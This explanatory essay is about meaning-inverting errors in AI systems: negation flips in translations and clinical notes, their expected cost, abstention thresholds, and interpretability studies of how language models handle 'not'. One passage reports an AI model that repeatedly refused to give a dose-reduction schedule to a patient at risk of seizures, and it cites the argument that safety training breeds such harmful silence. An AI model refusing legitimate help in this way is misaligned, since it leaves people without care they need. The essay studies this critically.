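# Meaning-inverting errors in AI systems and why they deserve special weight

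## What counts as a meaning-inverting error

A meaning-inverting error, or inversion, is a mistake in which an AI system asserts, permits or does the opposite of what its input stated. Inversions can occur whenever a system has to preserve meaning, such as when it translates English into Spanish, writes a doctor's notes from a consultation, or carries out a written instruction as a software agent.

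A hospital might send a patient home with a sheet that reads "Do not take aspirin for seven days." A system that has to translate, shorten or retype that line can damage it in at least five ways:

- A spelling slip: "Do not take asprin for seven days."
- An omission, which leaves out information: "Do not take aspirin."
- A fabrication, which adds information that the input never contained: "Do not take aspirin or vitamin C for seven days."
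- A wrong number: "Do not take aspirin for two days."
- An inversion: "Take aspirin for seven days."

Most patients would read past the spelling error. The omission leads them to avoid aspirin for longer than they need to, and the fabrication leads them to consume less vitamin C. The wrong number could be serious because the patient starts taking aspirin too early, but they still follow the hospital's instruction for the first two days. The inversion leads the patient to take aspirin from the first day, which is exactly what the hospital ruled out.

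Nothing on the page reveals the inversion, either, whereas other errors can be much more conspicuous. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers to explain what machine-translated instructions meant. In one Armenian translation, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile", as something the patient could take for pain. Few people would act on such an obvious error. In a Chinese translation, the blood thinner Coumadin became "soybean", so the instruction was to take no more soybean until the doctor had looked at the results. This is a borderline case. It isn't an inversion, because the prohibition survived and only its object changed, but a patient who gives up soybean and keeps taking Coumadin is in the same danger as if the instruction had been inverted.

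Researchers sometimes produce inversions on purpose as test material. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of how to score machine translation, used the language model GPT-5.5 to turn affirmative sentences negative and negative ones affirmative. The model had to keep word order and length as close to the original as possible, and to change names, numbers and other content words only where the reversal required it. The resulting sentences are fluent and on the right topic but have the wrong meaning.

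### The edges of the definition

Whether a translation inverts meaning depends on the input, not on the facts. If the hospital's sheet contains a mistake and the translation repeats it, the translation contains no inversion. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, a set of guidelines for translators who label serious errors, follows the same principle. If a source sentence claims that it is safe to wander around Mexico City alone late at night, a translation that repeats the claim passes.

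An inversion is also narrower than a contradiction. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) call two sentences contradictory when they describe the same event and are extremely unlikely to be true together. They chose this over the strict logical test, which requires that the sentences cannot both be true, because that test misses pairs that readers would call contradictory. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true, but readers will see a contradiction if they take both to describe the same sale. The definition also covers two reports that give different death tolls for one explosion, though neither report is the opposite of the other.

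Inversions can also overlap with omissions and fabrications. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, sort the errors in AI-written clinical notes into omissions, where relevant information is missing, and hallucinations, where the note contains information that the consultation did not. They list negation as a type of hallucination, alongside fabrication. This makes sense to a reader of the note, because recording a fever the patient denied adds a false claim. But the system may have produced that claim by leaving out the word "no", which would make the error an omission if we classified it by the change in wording. Classifying it by the change in meaning, as an inversion, is more useful here because the patient's treatment depends on the meaning.

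### The forms an inversion takes

Many inversions involve a negation cue, a negating word such as "not", "never" or "without". In the simplest case, the cue disappears. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, found an example in the best Turkish-to-English entry of a 2018 translation competition. The original was a warning not to run for public office if you can't take heat from voters. The system translated it as a statement that people who can't take criticism from voters are candidates.

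A system can also add a negation cue. In Specia's example, "I never wrote this article, I just edited it" is translated to mean that the writer never edited it either.

Sometimes the output keeps the negation cue but attaches it to the wrong part of the sentence. In *Translating Negation*, Fancellu and Webber manually examined the output of a Chinese-to-English system that predates today's language models. One source sentence described a man who never showed any bias against the speaker, even though the speaker had complained to him. The English version attached "never" to another verb, so the man "never mentioned" something and the bias was no longer negated. The translation also attributed the bias to the speaker and made China its target.

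The remaining forms need no cue. A system can choose the opposite word. In a case from *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a language model summarised a report on the removal of a blood clot and described a successful operation as unsuccessful. A system can also swap a prohibition for a permission or an order. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested discharge instructions from an emergency department. One of these, as Kurtzman reported for the University of California, was a doctor's advice to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it. The Spanish translation was "keep the medication". "Hold" behaves here much like a contronym, a word with two opposite meanings, such as "enjoin" (to order, or to forbid).

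A system can swap roles, attributing an action to the wrong person. De Marneffe and colleagues give the pair "Jacques Santer succeeded Jacques Delors" and "Delors succeeded Santer", which differ in little more than the order of the names. A system can also swap an increase for a decrease. In another of their pairs, one sentence describes capital punishment as a catalyst for crime and the other describes it as a deterrent. A summary would make the same kind of error if it said a drug raised blood pressure when the trial found that the drug lowered it.

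When these forms combine, the reversal is hard to trace to any one word. Hossain and colleagues quote a Lithuanian news item in which the lawyer for a dead motorcyclist's family asks the court to reverse a verdict of not guilty. In the machine translation, the lawyer asks for a nonexistent conviction to be lifted, and so appears to be arguing for the defendant.

### Cue, scope and polarity

Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something. In formal logic, negation simply reverses a statement's truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) contrasts this simplicity with the many ways natural languages express negation. English can use a separate word ("not"), a prefix or suffix ("unhappy", "fearless"), or an ordinary verb with a negative meaning. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025)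 lists "refuse", "lack" and "fail" among such verbs.

The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "Do not take aspirin, but keep taking your blood pressure tablets", the scope of "not" ends at the comma. A reader who extends it to the end of the sentence stops taking the tablets. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008), in *The BioScope corpus*, marked cues and scopes by hand in medical and biological texts. In this radiology sentence, square brackets mark the cue and round brackets mark the scope: "Stable appearance the right kidney ([without] hydronephrosis)." As the radiologist meant, "without" applies to the hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, and not to the kidney itself.

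Scope is often ambiguous. Vincze and colleagues discuss a sentence reporting "no primary impairment" of a hormone's metabolism in people with asthma, which may mean that there is no impairment at all or that there is one but it is not primary. Context often doesn't settle such cases, so the annotators adopted a rule of marking the widest scope available. "Everybody didn't leave", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed. Even the aspirin sentence could mean that the patient should avoid a seven-day course of aspirin but may take a tablet tonight, though no sensible patient would read it that way. Where both readings are plausible, a system that picks the unintended one has misread the sentence, but a judge who sees only the sentence has no good reason to call the result an inversion.

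Counting negation cues is a poor test. Fancellu and Webber accept "different" as a correct translation of a Chinese phrase that literally means "not similar", which drops the cue but keeps the meaning. Moving a cue can also be harmless, since "I don't want to go" and "I want not to go" mean the same thing. Some phrases contain a cue without denying anything. When a radiologist writes that swollen glands "cannot be completely excluded", the patient may well have them.

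### Contradictory, contrary and partial

Opposite statements can be contradictory or contrary. Contradictory statements, such as "the water is hot" and "the water is not hot", cannot both be true or both be false. Contrary statements, such as "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", cannot both be true but can both be false, since the water may be lukewarm. Word pairs divide in a similar way. *Neural models for Factual Inconsistency Classification with Explanations* (2023) separates simple opposites like pass and fail, where denying one implies the other, from gradable opposites like hot and cold, where it doesn't.

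The same holds for instructions. The contradictory of "Do not take aspirin" is "You may take aspirin", which lifts the ban. "Take aspirin" is a contrary, because it and the ban cannot both be in force, but neither is in force if the doctor leaves the choice to the patient. Changing the ban to either one is an inversion, although every patient who obeys the order will take aspirin and only some of those given permission will.

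The distinction matters most when the input already contains a negation. Logically, "cold" goes further than "not hot", and people seem to interpret the phrases that way too. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024), Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues had volunteers read phrases such as "not good" word by word and place their meaning on a scale with a mouse. For phrases with "not", the cursor moved first toward the adjective and then toward its opposite, but stopped short of where it ended up for the opposite word. The pairs tested included hot and cold. So a system that turns "not hot" into "cold" has exaggerated the meaning, while one that turns it into "hot" has inverted it.

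Inversions can also be partial, reversing one part of a message and keeping the rest. Specia puts replacing "possibly" with "with certainty" in the same category as dropping a "not". A doctor who writes "possibly pneumonia" is telling the reader that it may be pneumonia and that it may not be. "Certainly pneumonia" is consistent with the first part but denies the second. Vincze and colleagues marked doubt separately from denial, using a different style of bracket for words such as "possible" and "suggests".

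The category needs a limit so that it doesn't include every change of emphasis. Specia's guidelines allow a translation to weaken "I never said this" to "I did not say this", and "strongly recommend" to "recommend". It is reasonable to count an error as meaning-inverting if the output rules out something the input deliberately left open, or leaves open something the input ruled out.

### Language models, and where an inversion can enter

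A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a model is drafting a clinical note and has to choose the verb in "Patient ... chest pain". "Reports" and "denies" are both grammatical and common in such notes, but the choice between them determines whether the line records chest pain or its absence.

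The model is a stack of layers. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer revises these lists. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "aspirin" can reflect the "not" two words earlier. It also contains a feed-forward network, which then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Developers train the model on large amounts of text by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make the model follow instructions.

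An inversion can enter a system built around such a model before the model runs. If a speech recogniser transcribes "can't" as "can", it passes on a reversed sentence, even if every later step works perfectly. Kurtzman reports that some of Google Translate's mistakes also came from the input, because the doctors' English contained typing and grammar errors that wouldn't have misled an English reader.

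Meaning-inverting errors can also enter through retrieval. Many systems first search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model. The search often compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Petcu and colleagues give the example of a query for movies that do not feature Tom Hanks and a document stating that Forrest Gump features him. If the search returns that document, the model starts from material that answers the opposite question.

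Even when the input text is correct, the model can compute the wrong meaning if its layers fail to apply "not" to the words it negates. The output can also be wrong when the computation is sound, because the software that picks tokens may draw an improbable one, or a later program may cut a word such as "not" when shortening the answer to fit a form.

Training data can introduce an inversion. If the finetuning examples include prohibitions mislabelled as permissions, the model can learn the reversal as the correct answer and repeat it to every user. Data without errors can also fall short, and Petcu and colleagues suggest that popular training sets may contain too little negation for models to learn it well.

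## What an inversion costs compared with other errors

The harm an error does depends on what the reader does next. Suppose a hospital's system leaves a blank in one discharge instruction out of every hundred, such as "Aspirin: ____ for seven days." The patient sees the gap, phones the ward and loses a little time, a harm we can call c. If the system instead inverts one instruction in a hundred, some patients find the line odd and phone the ward, which again does harm c. The others take aspirin when they shouldn't, which does an average harm of L.

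If e is the error rate and d is the chance that a reader notices an inversion before acting on it, the expected cost per instruction is:

- for a visible omission, e × c
- for an inversion, e × [(1 − d) × L + d × c]

Suppose 1% of instructions contain an error, a phone call to clear it up costs 1, a wrong action costs 100, and readers notice three inversions in ten. If every omission leads to a phone call, omissions cost an average of 0.01 per instruction. Inversions cost 0.01 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1), or about 0.70, which is 70 times as much.

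These inputs are illustrative, so it matters how much the result depends on them. An inversion costs e × (1 − d) × (L − c) more than a visible omission. For any given error rate, this extra cost disappears only when every reader notices the inversion or when acting on it costs no more than a phone call. The table shows how many times as costly an inversion is as a visible omission, with c fixed at 1; the error rate cancels out of this ratio.

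| Chance of noticing | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 7.3 | 70 | 700 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 101 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the stakes are high, vigilance protects readers from inversions less than one might expect. If a gap or a caught inversion takes one phone call to resolve, and a wrong action is as bad as making 1,000 calls, then for readers who catch 99 inversions in 100, the average inversion is still about 11 times as bad as a gap.

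### Omissions that nobody sees

The model understates the harm of omissions because it assumes that readers notice them, and often they can't. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems that give medical advice and warned that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

If the hospital's system deletes the whole aspirin line, the patient does whatever they would have done without it. Suppose one patient in five takes aspirin out of habit, and one in ten notices that the sheet is missing something. The average harm from each deletion is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 100, or about 18. The average harm from an inversion is about 70, so an inversion is roughly four times as bad as a deletion, rather than 70 times.

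The remaining factor of four arises because a deletion leaves patients to their habits, which are dangerous for only some of them, while an inversion leads everyone who trusts the sheet toward the harmful act. This difference depends on what the habits are. If every patient took aspirin daily, the harm from the deletion would be about 90, more than from the inversion, because fewer patients would notice the deletion.

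### Flipped messages and lost messages

Information theory also helps explain why a visible gap does little harm. A channel is anything that carries messages and may damage them. Its capacity is the most information per message that a sender can get through with as few errors as they like, given ideal encoding. Capacity is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

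A channel that loses 5% of its yes/no messages and marks each loss has a capacity of 0.95 bits per message, because the receiver knows which messages are missing and can trust the rest. A channel that instead flips 5% of the messages, turning yes into no or no into yes, has a capacity of 1 − H(0.05), or about 0.71 bits. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the receiver's uncertainty about whether a given message was flipped. At the same 5% error rate, flips therefore destroy nearly six times as much information as marked losses do.

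In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon explained why errors reduce a channel's rate by more than the number of wrong digits. If a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips 1% of them at random, its rate is 919 bits a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the ten expected errors, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If it flips half of them, the rate is zero rather than 500, because the receiver could do equally well by ignoring the channel and tossing a coin.

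Shannon also imagined an observer who sees both the original and the received digits and sends corrections. The observer only has to report where the errors are, because a binary digit known to be wrong has only one possible correct value. Reporting those positions takes H(p) bits per digit, which is exactly the capacity lost to the flips, so the entire loss comes from not knowing which digits are wrong.

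A channel that flips every yes-or-no message loses no information, because a receiver who knows the rule can reverse each one without working out which were flipped. Likewise, a channel that flips 95% of messages is as good as one that flips 5%. The worst channel flips half.

Losses can also go unmarked. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) studies a channel that deletes digits and closes up the space. If it deletes the second and fifth digits of 101100, the receiver gets 1110, whereas a channel that marks its losses would deliver 1?11?0. With 5% of digits deleted, the capacity is about 0.733 bits, to within 0.004. That is close to the flipping channel's 0.71 and far below the 0.95 of a channel that marks its losses, which suggests that most of the damage comes from the receiver not knowing which digits are missing. The comparison overstates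 the harm of unmarked omissions in ordinary text, though, because a deleted digit also leaves the receiver unsure about the position of every later digit, while a missing line on a discharge sheet doesn't scramble the lines below it.

Capacity illustrates the value of knowing where errors are, but it doesn't measure harm. It counts every bit equally, whether the message concerns a blood thinner or a parking space. It also applies only when the receiver knows the error rate and the sender can spread each message over long, redundant codes. A patient reads one line once and doesn't know the error rate. A channel that flips every message has full capacity, yet it is the most dangerous channel for a patient who trusts the sheet.

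### When a system should leave a gap

A translation system often has some indication of whether its draft is right, and developers can let it leave a flagged gap when confidence is low. They then have to decide how much confidence to require before it prints an instruction such as "Take aspirin".

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a statement is true with probability p. Acting on it when it is false is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Failing to act on it when it is true is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Then:

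- acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average
- not acting costs p × C_FN on average
- acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the rule is to choose the more likely option. Otherwise the best choice can be the less likely option. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use cancer diagnosis as an example. Missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm, so the threshold is well below one half and a doctor should investigate even when cancer is unlikely. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

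The costs have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a violation of this rule in a published dataset of German loan applicants, whose cost table assigned a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. The bank lends no money in either case, so its cash is the same.

The same mistake is easy to make with the aspirin sheet. A gap means the patient has to make a phone call, whether or not the unprinted draft was correct. If the harm of that call is 1 and the harm of a wrong instruction is 100, a false positive (printing a wrong instruction) does 100 − 1 = 99 more harm than a gap, and a false negative (withholding a correct one) does 1 more than printing it. The threshold for printing is therefore 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%. A system that is 95% sure of its draft should still leave the gap, since printing does an average harm of 5 and the phone call does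 1. If readers catch three inversions in ten, the threshold falls only to 98.6%.

The rule depends heavily on costs that people rarely know exactly. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to deciding whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence or be routed outside it. The study sets the cost of one mistake at 1 and tries seven values from 0.1 to 9 for the other. As the second cost rises, the threshold falls from 91% to 10%.

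*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for tests of language models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. At t = 99%, a mistake loses 99 points, the same ratio as on the aspirin sheet. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined mark answers only as right or wrong. Under that scheme a guess never scores lower than not answering, so tuning a model to do well on these benchmarks doesn't encourage it to say "I don't know".

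Models can be trained to follow such a target, but so far only roughly. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to read the target from its prompt and decide whether to answer. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the training targets stopped at 90%, well below what the aspirin sheet requires.

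### Other errors can be worse

A wrong number can do more damage than a lost "not". *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* describes a nurse who prepared 20 mg of vincristine, a cancer drug, when the prescription was for 2.0 mg. Colleagues discovered the mistake the same afternoon, but the patient suffered serious neurological harm and died seven months later. Dose errors are not unusual. Zakharov, Tomas and Pelclova (2012), in *Medication errors*, reviewed 215 calls to a Czech poisons centre about mistakes by health professionals, and 60.9% concerned the wrong dose. People made all of these errors, but a language model that misplaces a decimal point would produce the same tenfold error.

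Meanwhile, some inversions do no harm at all. If a hospital's letter ends "Please hesitate to call us", nobody will hesitate.

By the expected-loss argument, an error has a high expected loss when readers don't notice it in time and it leads them to do something harmful. Inversions deserve special weight because they belong to this group, but the group also includes errors that don't involve negation. A tenfold error in a dose fits the description as well as a reversed prohibition does, and it should carry similar weight. A misspelt drug name or a visible gap usually doesn't fit. It would therefore be wrong to rank every inversion above every other error.

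In the model, d covers only errors that someone catches before acting on them. The nurse's colleagues noticed the vincristine error within hours, but the patient had already received the drug, so it doesn't count toward d.

### Absurd inversions

Many inversions are as silly as "Please hesitate to call us", and readers correct them easily. This is a good reason to use a high value of d, but the average cost depends mostly on the less obvious inversions. Suppose every reader spots nine in ten inversions because they are absurd, and readers catch three in ten of the rest. Using the earlier costs, the average inversion then costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 70.3, or about 8 times as much as a visible omission. For the average to fall to twice the cost of a visible omission, readers would have to catch about 99% of all inversions.

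Whether an error seems absurd also depends on the reader. A surgeon would probably question "Take aspirin for seven days" on a sheet for someone who has just had an operation, but the patient may know that many people take aspirin every day on medical advice and see nothing odd. The people who rely most on a translation or summary tend to be those least able to tell that it is wrong, because they can't read the original or don't have time to. Experiments are needed to find out whether they notice, and the results will differ between settings.

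### Error type is only a proxy for severity

The same change in wording can cause very different amounts of harm. Dropping "not" from "Do not park in bay 4" leads to a parking ticket, while dropping it from "Do not take aspirin" may lead to a haemorrhage. Losses also vary within a single type of error in Elkan's bank example, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank whatever the payment was worth. Theory handles this variation easily, since the threshold can differ from one record to the next, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes.

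It is hard to determine how much harm an error on each record would do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It settles for stated thresholds that may be somewhat arbitrary.

Wu and colleagues measured severity directly. They had three board-certified physicians per case rate the possible actions for 100 medical consultations, 4,249 actions in all, on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a score of 1 meant that recommending it could. The physicians judged each action for that patient, without regard to the type of error. Their ratings are better evidence of severity than any rule about error types, but they required 12,747 separate judgements.

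The objection is correct, and it limits what weighting errors by type can do. An average cost of 100 might describe a hundred similar inversions, or 99 that cost 1 each and one that costs 9,901. In the second case, a checker that treats all inversions alike would spend 99% of its effort on the minor ones.

Error type is still useful where no one can rate consequences, because a translator can often see that a sentence has been reversed without knowing anything about the patient. It also carries information about d. A panel that rates how bad an action would be isn't rating how likely the reader is to catch the mistake, and a fluent reversal is hard to notice. It makes sense to rate consequences directly where experts are available, and otherwise to combine error type with the subject of the sentence, so that a reversed drug instruction counts for more than a reversed parking notice.

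### Rare inversions and common omissions

Even if each inversion does a lot of harm, a system may make so few that they add little to the total. Under the illustrative figures, one inversion does as much harm as 70 visible omissions or four silent ones. A system that silently drops five lines for every one it reverses therefore does more harm through its omissions than its inversions.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Wu and colleagues, who evaluated 20 recent language models and four search-based clinical tools. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

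Those omissions differ somewhat from the kind in the aspirin example. Wu and colleagues counted an omission when a system failed to recommend something the physicians thought necessary, so the missing advice was never in the input. Their automated grader also often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The remaining errors were inappropriate recommendations of every kind, so we can't tell from the study how many were inversions. The study does show that a safety programme aimed only at wrong statements would miss most of the severe errors in systems that give advice.

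The weight of an inversion is how much it should count when it happens, however often inversions occur. Multiplying each error's weight by its frequency then shows which errors do the most harm. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the frequency of a class of cases has the same effect on the decision rule as doubling the weight given to missing one.

Rare errors most need extra weight. If 1% of translations contain an inversion, a checker that approves every translation is right 99% of the time but never catches an inversion. Ling and Sheng note that a classifier like this is often the best choice when all mistakes are weighted equally and the aim is accuracy.

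Weighting inversions too heavily also causes harm. If the threshold rule treats a gap as harmless, the threshold rises to 100%, and a system that is never completely certain leaves every line blank. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) argues that safety training may be pushing models toward this by punishing harmful statements heavily and harmful silence hardly at all. In one test, a patient had taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, had ten days of tablets left and couldn't get a new prescription. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but in all five attempts it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When the question came from a psychiatrist treating such a patient, the model gave a schedule every time.

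Gringras wrote the scenarios to set caution against helpfulness, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The two versions also differed in more than the identity of the person asking. Still, the test showed that graders overlook omissions too, which makes it harder to balance the penalties in practice. Gringras had two AI models score the same answers, and in 477 of the 551 answers where one model found a harmful omission, the other found none.

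## How language models process "not", and where it fails

Researchers documented language models' trouble with "not" well before chatbots became common, though the early results come from models that are now outdated. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested several models on sentences with a missing word. BERT, a masked language model trained to fill in hidden words, completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability in the second sentence. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models that generate text from left to right, and found that larger models were worse at completing negated sentences. In the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model made the fewest mistakes on lines such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". On tests of whether one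 sentence follows from another when negation is involved, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and only models finetuned to follow instructions beat chance.

A shortage of negation in training data, the cause Petcu and colleagues suspect, can't fully explain these failures. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It memorised the sentences it saw, but got only about 20% right when it had to infer a new one, such as "x is not bad" from "x is good". When they finetuned BERT on sentences labelled true or false, it scored 100%, so the model could learn negation even though training it to fill in missing words hadn't taught it.

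### How often newer models repeat the original answer

Newer models react to "not" much more than older ones, but they still often answer as if it weren't there. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question, so a model that answers "Madrid" to both has inverted the second question's meaning.

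The pairs come from six existing benchmarks, which cover facts, reasoning about invented worlds, and questions about images. A program inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked whether each result was grammatical and unambiguous, and whether the negation applied to the whole statement. About 17% of the 126,756 candidates failed, leaving 105,048 pairs. Most failures involved "never", because saying that a city was never the capital also makes a claim about the past.

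The scoring has three stages, and each applies only to the cases that passed the stage before:

- accuracy on the original question
- the answer change rate, which is the share of correctly answered questions where the model gives a different answer once the question contains a negation
- the category preservation rate, which is the share of those new answers that are the right kind of thing, so that "Paris" passes and "banana" fails

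These are the averages on the half of the data that Yoon and colleagues reserved for testing.

| Model | Original question right | Answer changed under negation | New answer in the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
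| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

The models repeated a correct original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. When a model changed its answer, it nearly always stayed within the right category.

Neither of these two is the strongest model its developer now offers. Google's larger Gemma 3 models repeated themselves less than the smaller ones, so stronger models may well do better than the table suggests. But general ability isn't the only factor, since Gemma 3 27B did better than both commercial models even though it got fewer of the original questions right.

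Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. They also repeated it more often when it was their habitual reply to negated questions of the same kind. For example, a model might tend to say "Paris" whenever someone asks what is not the capital of a country, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues found this pattern in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark they examined. Part of the pattern comes from the measurement itself, because repeated answers count toward deciding which reply is habitual. If a model keeps repeating "football" for questions about footballers, "football" becomes its habitual answer.

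### The route from "not" to the answer

Yoon and colleagues used activation patching to trace the effect of "not" through four open models. In this method, the researcher runs a model on two nearly identical prompts, here with and without "not", and saves the numbers the model computes along the way. The researcher then reruns the negated prompt, replacing some of its numbers with those from the original prompt. If the model goes back to "Madrid", the replaced numbers were carrying the effect of "not". Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher switches off a component, or cuts off its input, and sees what changes.

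To measure a patch's effect, let g = log P("Paris") − log P("Madrid"), the model's preference for the new answer over the original one. If g is −6 on the original prompt and +2 on the negated prompt, and patching lowers it from +2 to 0, the patch has undone (2 − 0) / (2 − (−6)), or 25%, of the effect of "not".

In Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, a successful answer comes about in four steps:

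1. In early layers (8 to 11), attention heads copy information from "not" to the words that name the kind of answer wanted, "the capital of". Patching this path undoes up to 15% of the effect.
2. In middle layers (22 to 25), attention carries the information on to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Patching the path from "the capital of" to the last token undoes up to 22%. Very little travels directly from "not" to the last token, and patching that path undoes only 1.3%.
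3. At the last token, "not" shifts the model's numbers in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues call this shared shift the negation signal. When they subtracted it, the model returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases.
4. In later layers, three groups of components respond to the signal. Heads that retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain" attend to it less. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities. A small set of neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, then favours a particular replacement such as "Paris".

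Psychological research that Yoon and colleagues cite suggests that people call the original answer to mind and use it to work out what to exclude. Gemma instead suppresses the original answer and promotes a stock alternative, and nothing in the process guarantees that the two differ.

The evidence for this account is good but partial. When Yoon and colleagues restored five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to their values from the original prompt, they undid 35% of the effect of "not", compared with about 2% for randomly chosen components. The restored components clearly matter, but they don't account for most of the effect. The neurons also work mainly by making "Madrid" less likely, rather than by promoting an alternative as the account describes. Doubling their response to "not" lowered the log-probability of "Madrid" by 8.3 and that of the alternative by 1.1.

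The negation signal is also less distinct in other model families. In a follow-up on factual questions, with a layer chosen for each model, subtracting the signal restored Gemma 3 12B's original answer in 57% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B's in only 21% and Qwen3.5 9B's in 11%.

When Gemma fails, the same mechanism operates, but more weakly. In one attention head that retrieves the original answer, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when Gemma succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" made Gemma abandon the original answer in about 41% of the cases where it had been repeating it. Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to develop a training method that requires a larger correction when the model is more confident in its original answer.

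Yoon and colleagues found no evidence that confident answers survive because the model retrieves them too strongly for the correction to overcome. In all four models, the heads they had identified as retrieving the original answer gave it no more support in failures than in successes. Confidence and repetition are correlated, but the cause has not been demonstrated.

### Late layers that undo the work

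Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, instead attribute the failures to late attention layers that work against a correct computation. They studied versions of six models, each with about 7 billion weights, that had not yet been finetuned to follow instructions. They used 648 pairs of prompts, each with an affirmative version and a negated one, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they compared two candidate answers, such as "frog" for the affirmative version and "dog" for the negated one.

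Let Δ be the model's score for "dog" minus its score for "frog". The model is accurate on a negated prompt if Δ is above zero there. It is sensitive to negation if Δ is higher on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one. If "not" raises Δ from −5 to −1, the model is sensitive to negation but still inaccurate, because it scores "frog" above "dog".

All six models fit this description. They were right on 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts and only 45% to 58% of negated ones, yet their sensitivity was 95% or higher. High sensitivity is easy to achieve, since a shift from −5 to −4.9 counts as much as a shift from −5 to +5, but it does show that the models don't ignore "not" entirely.

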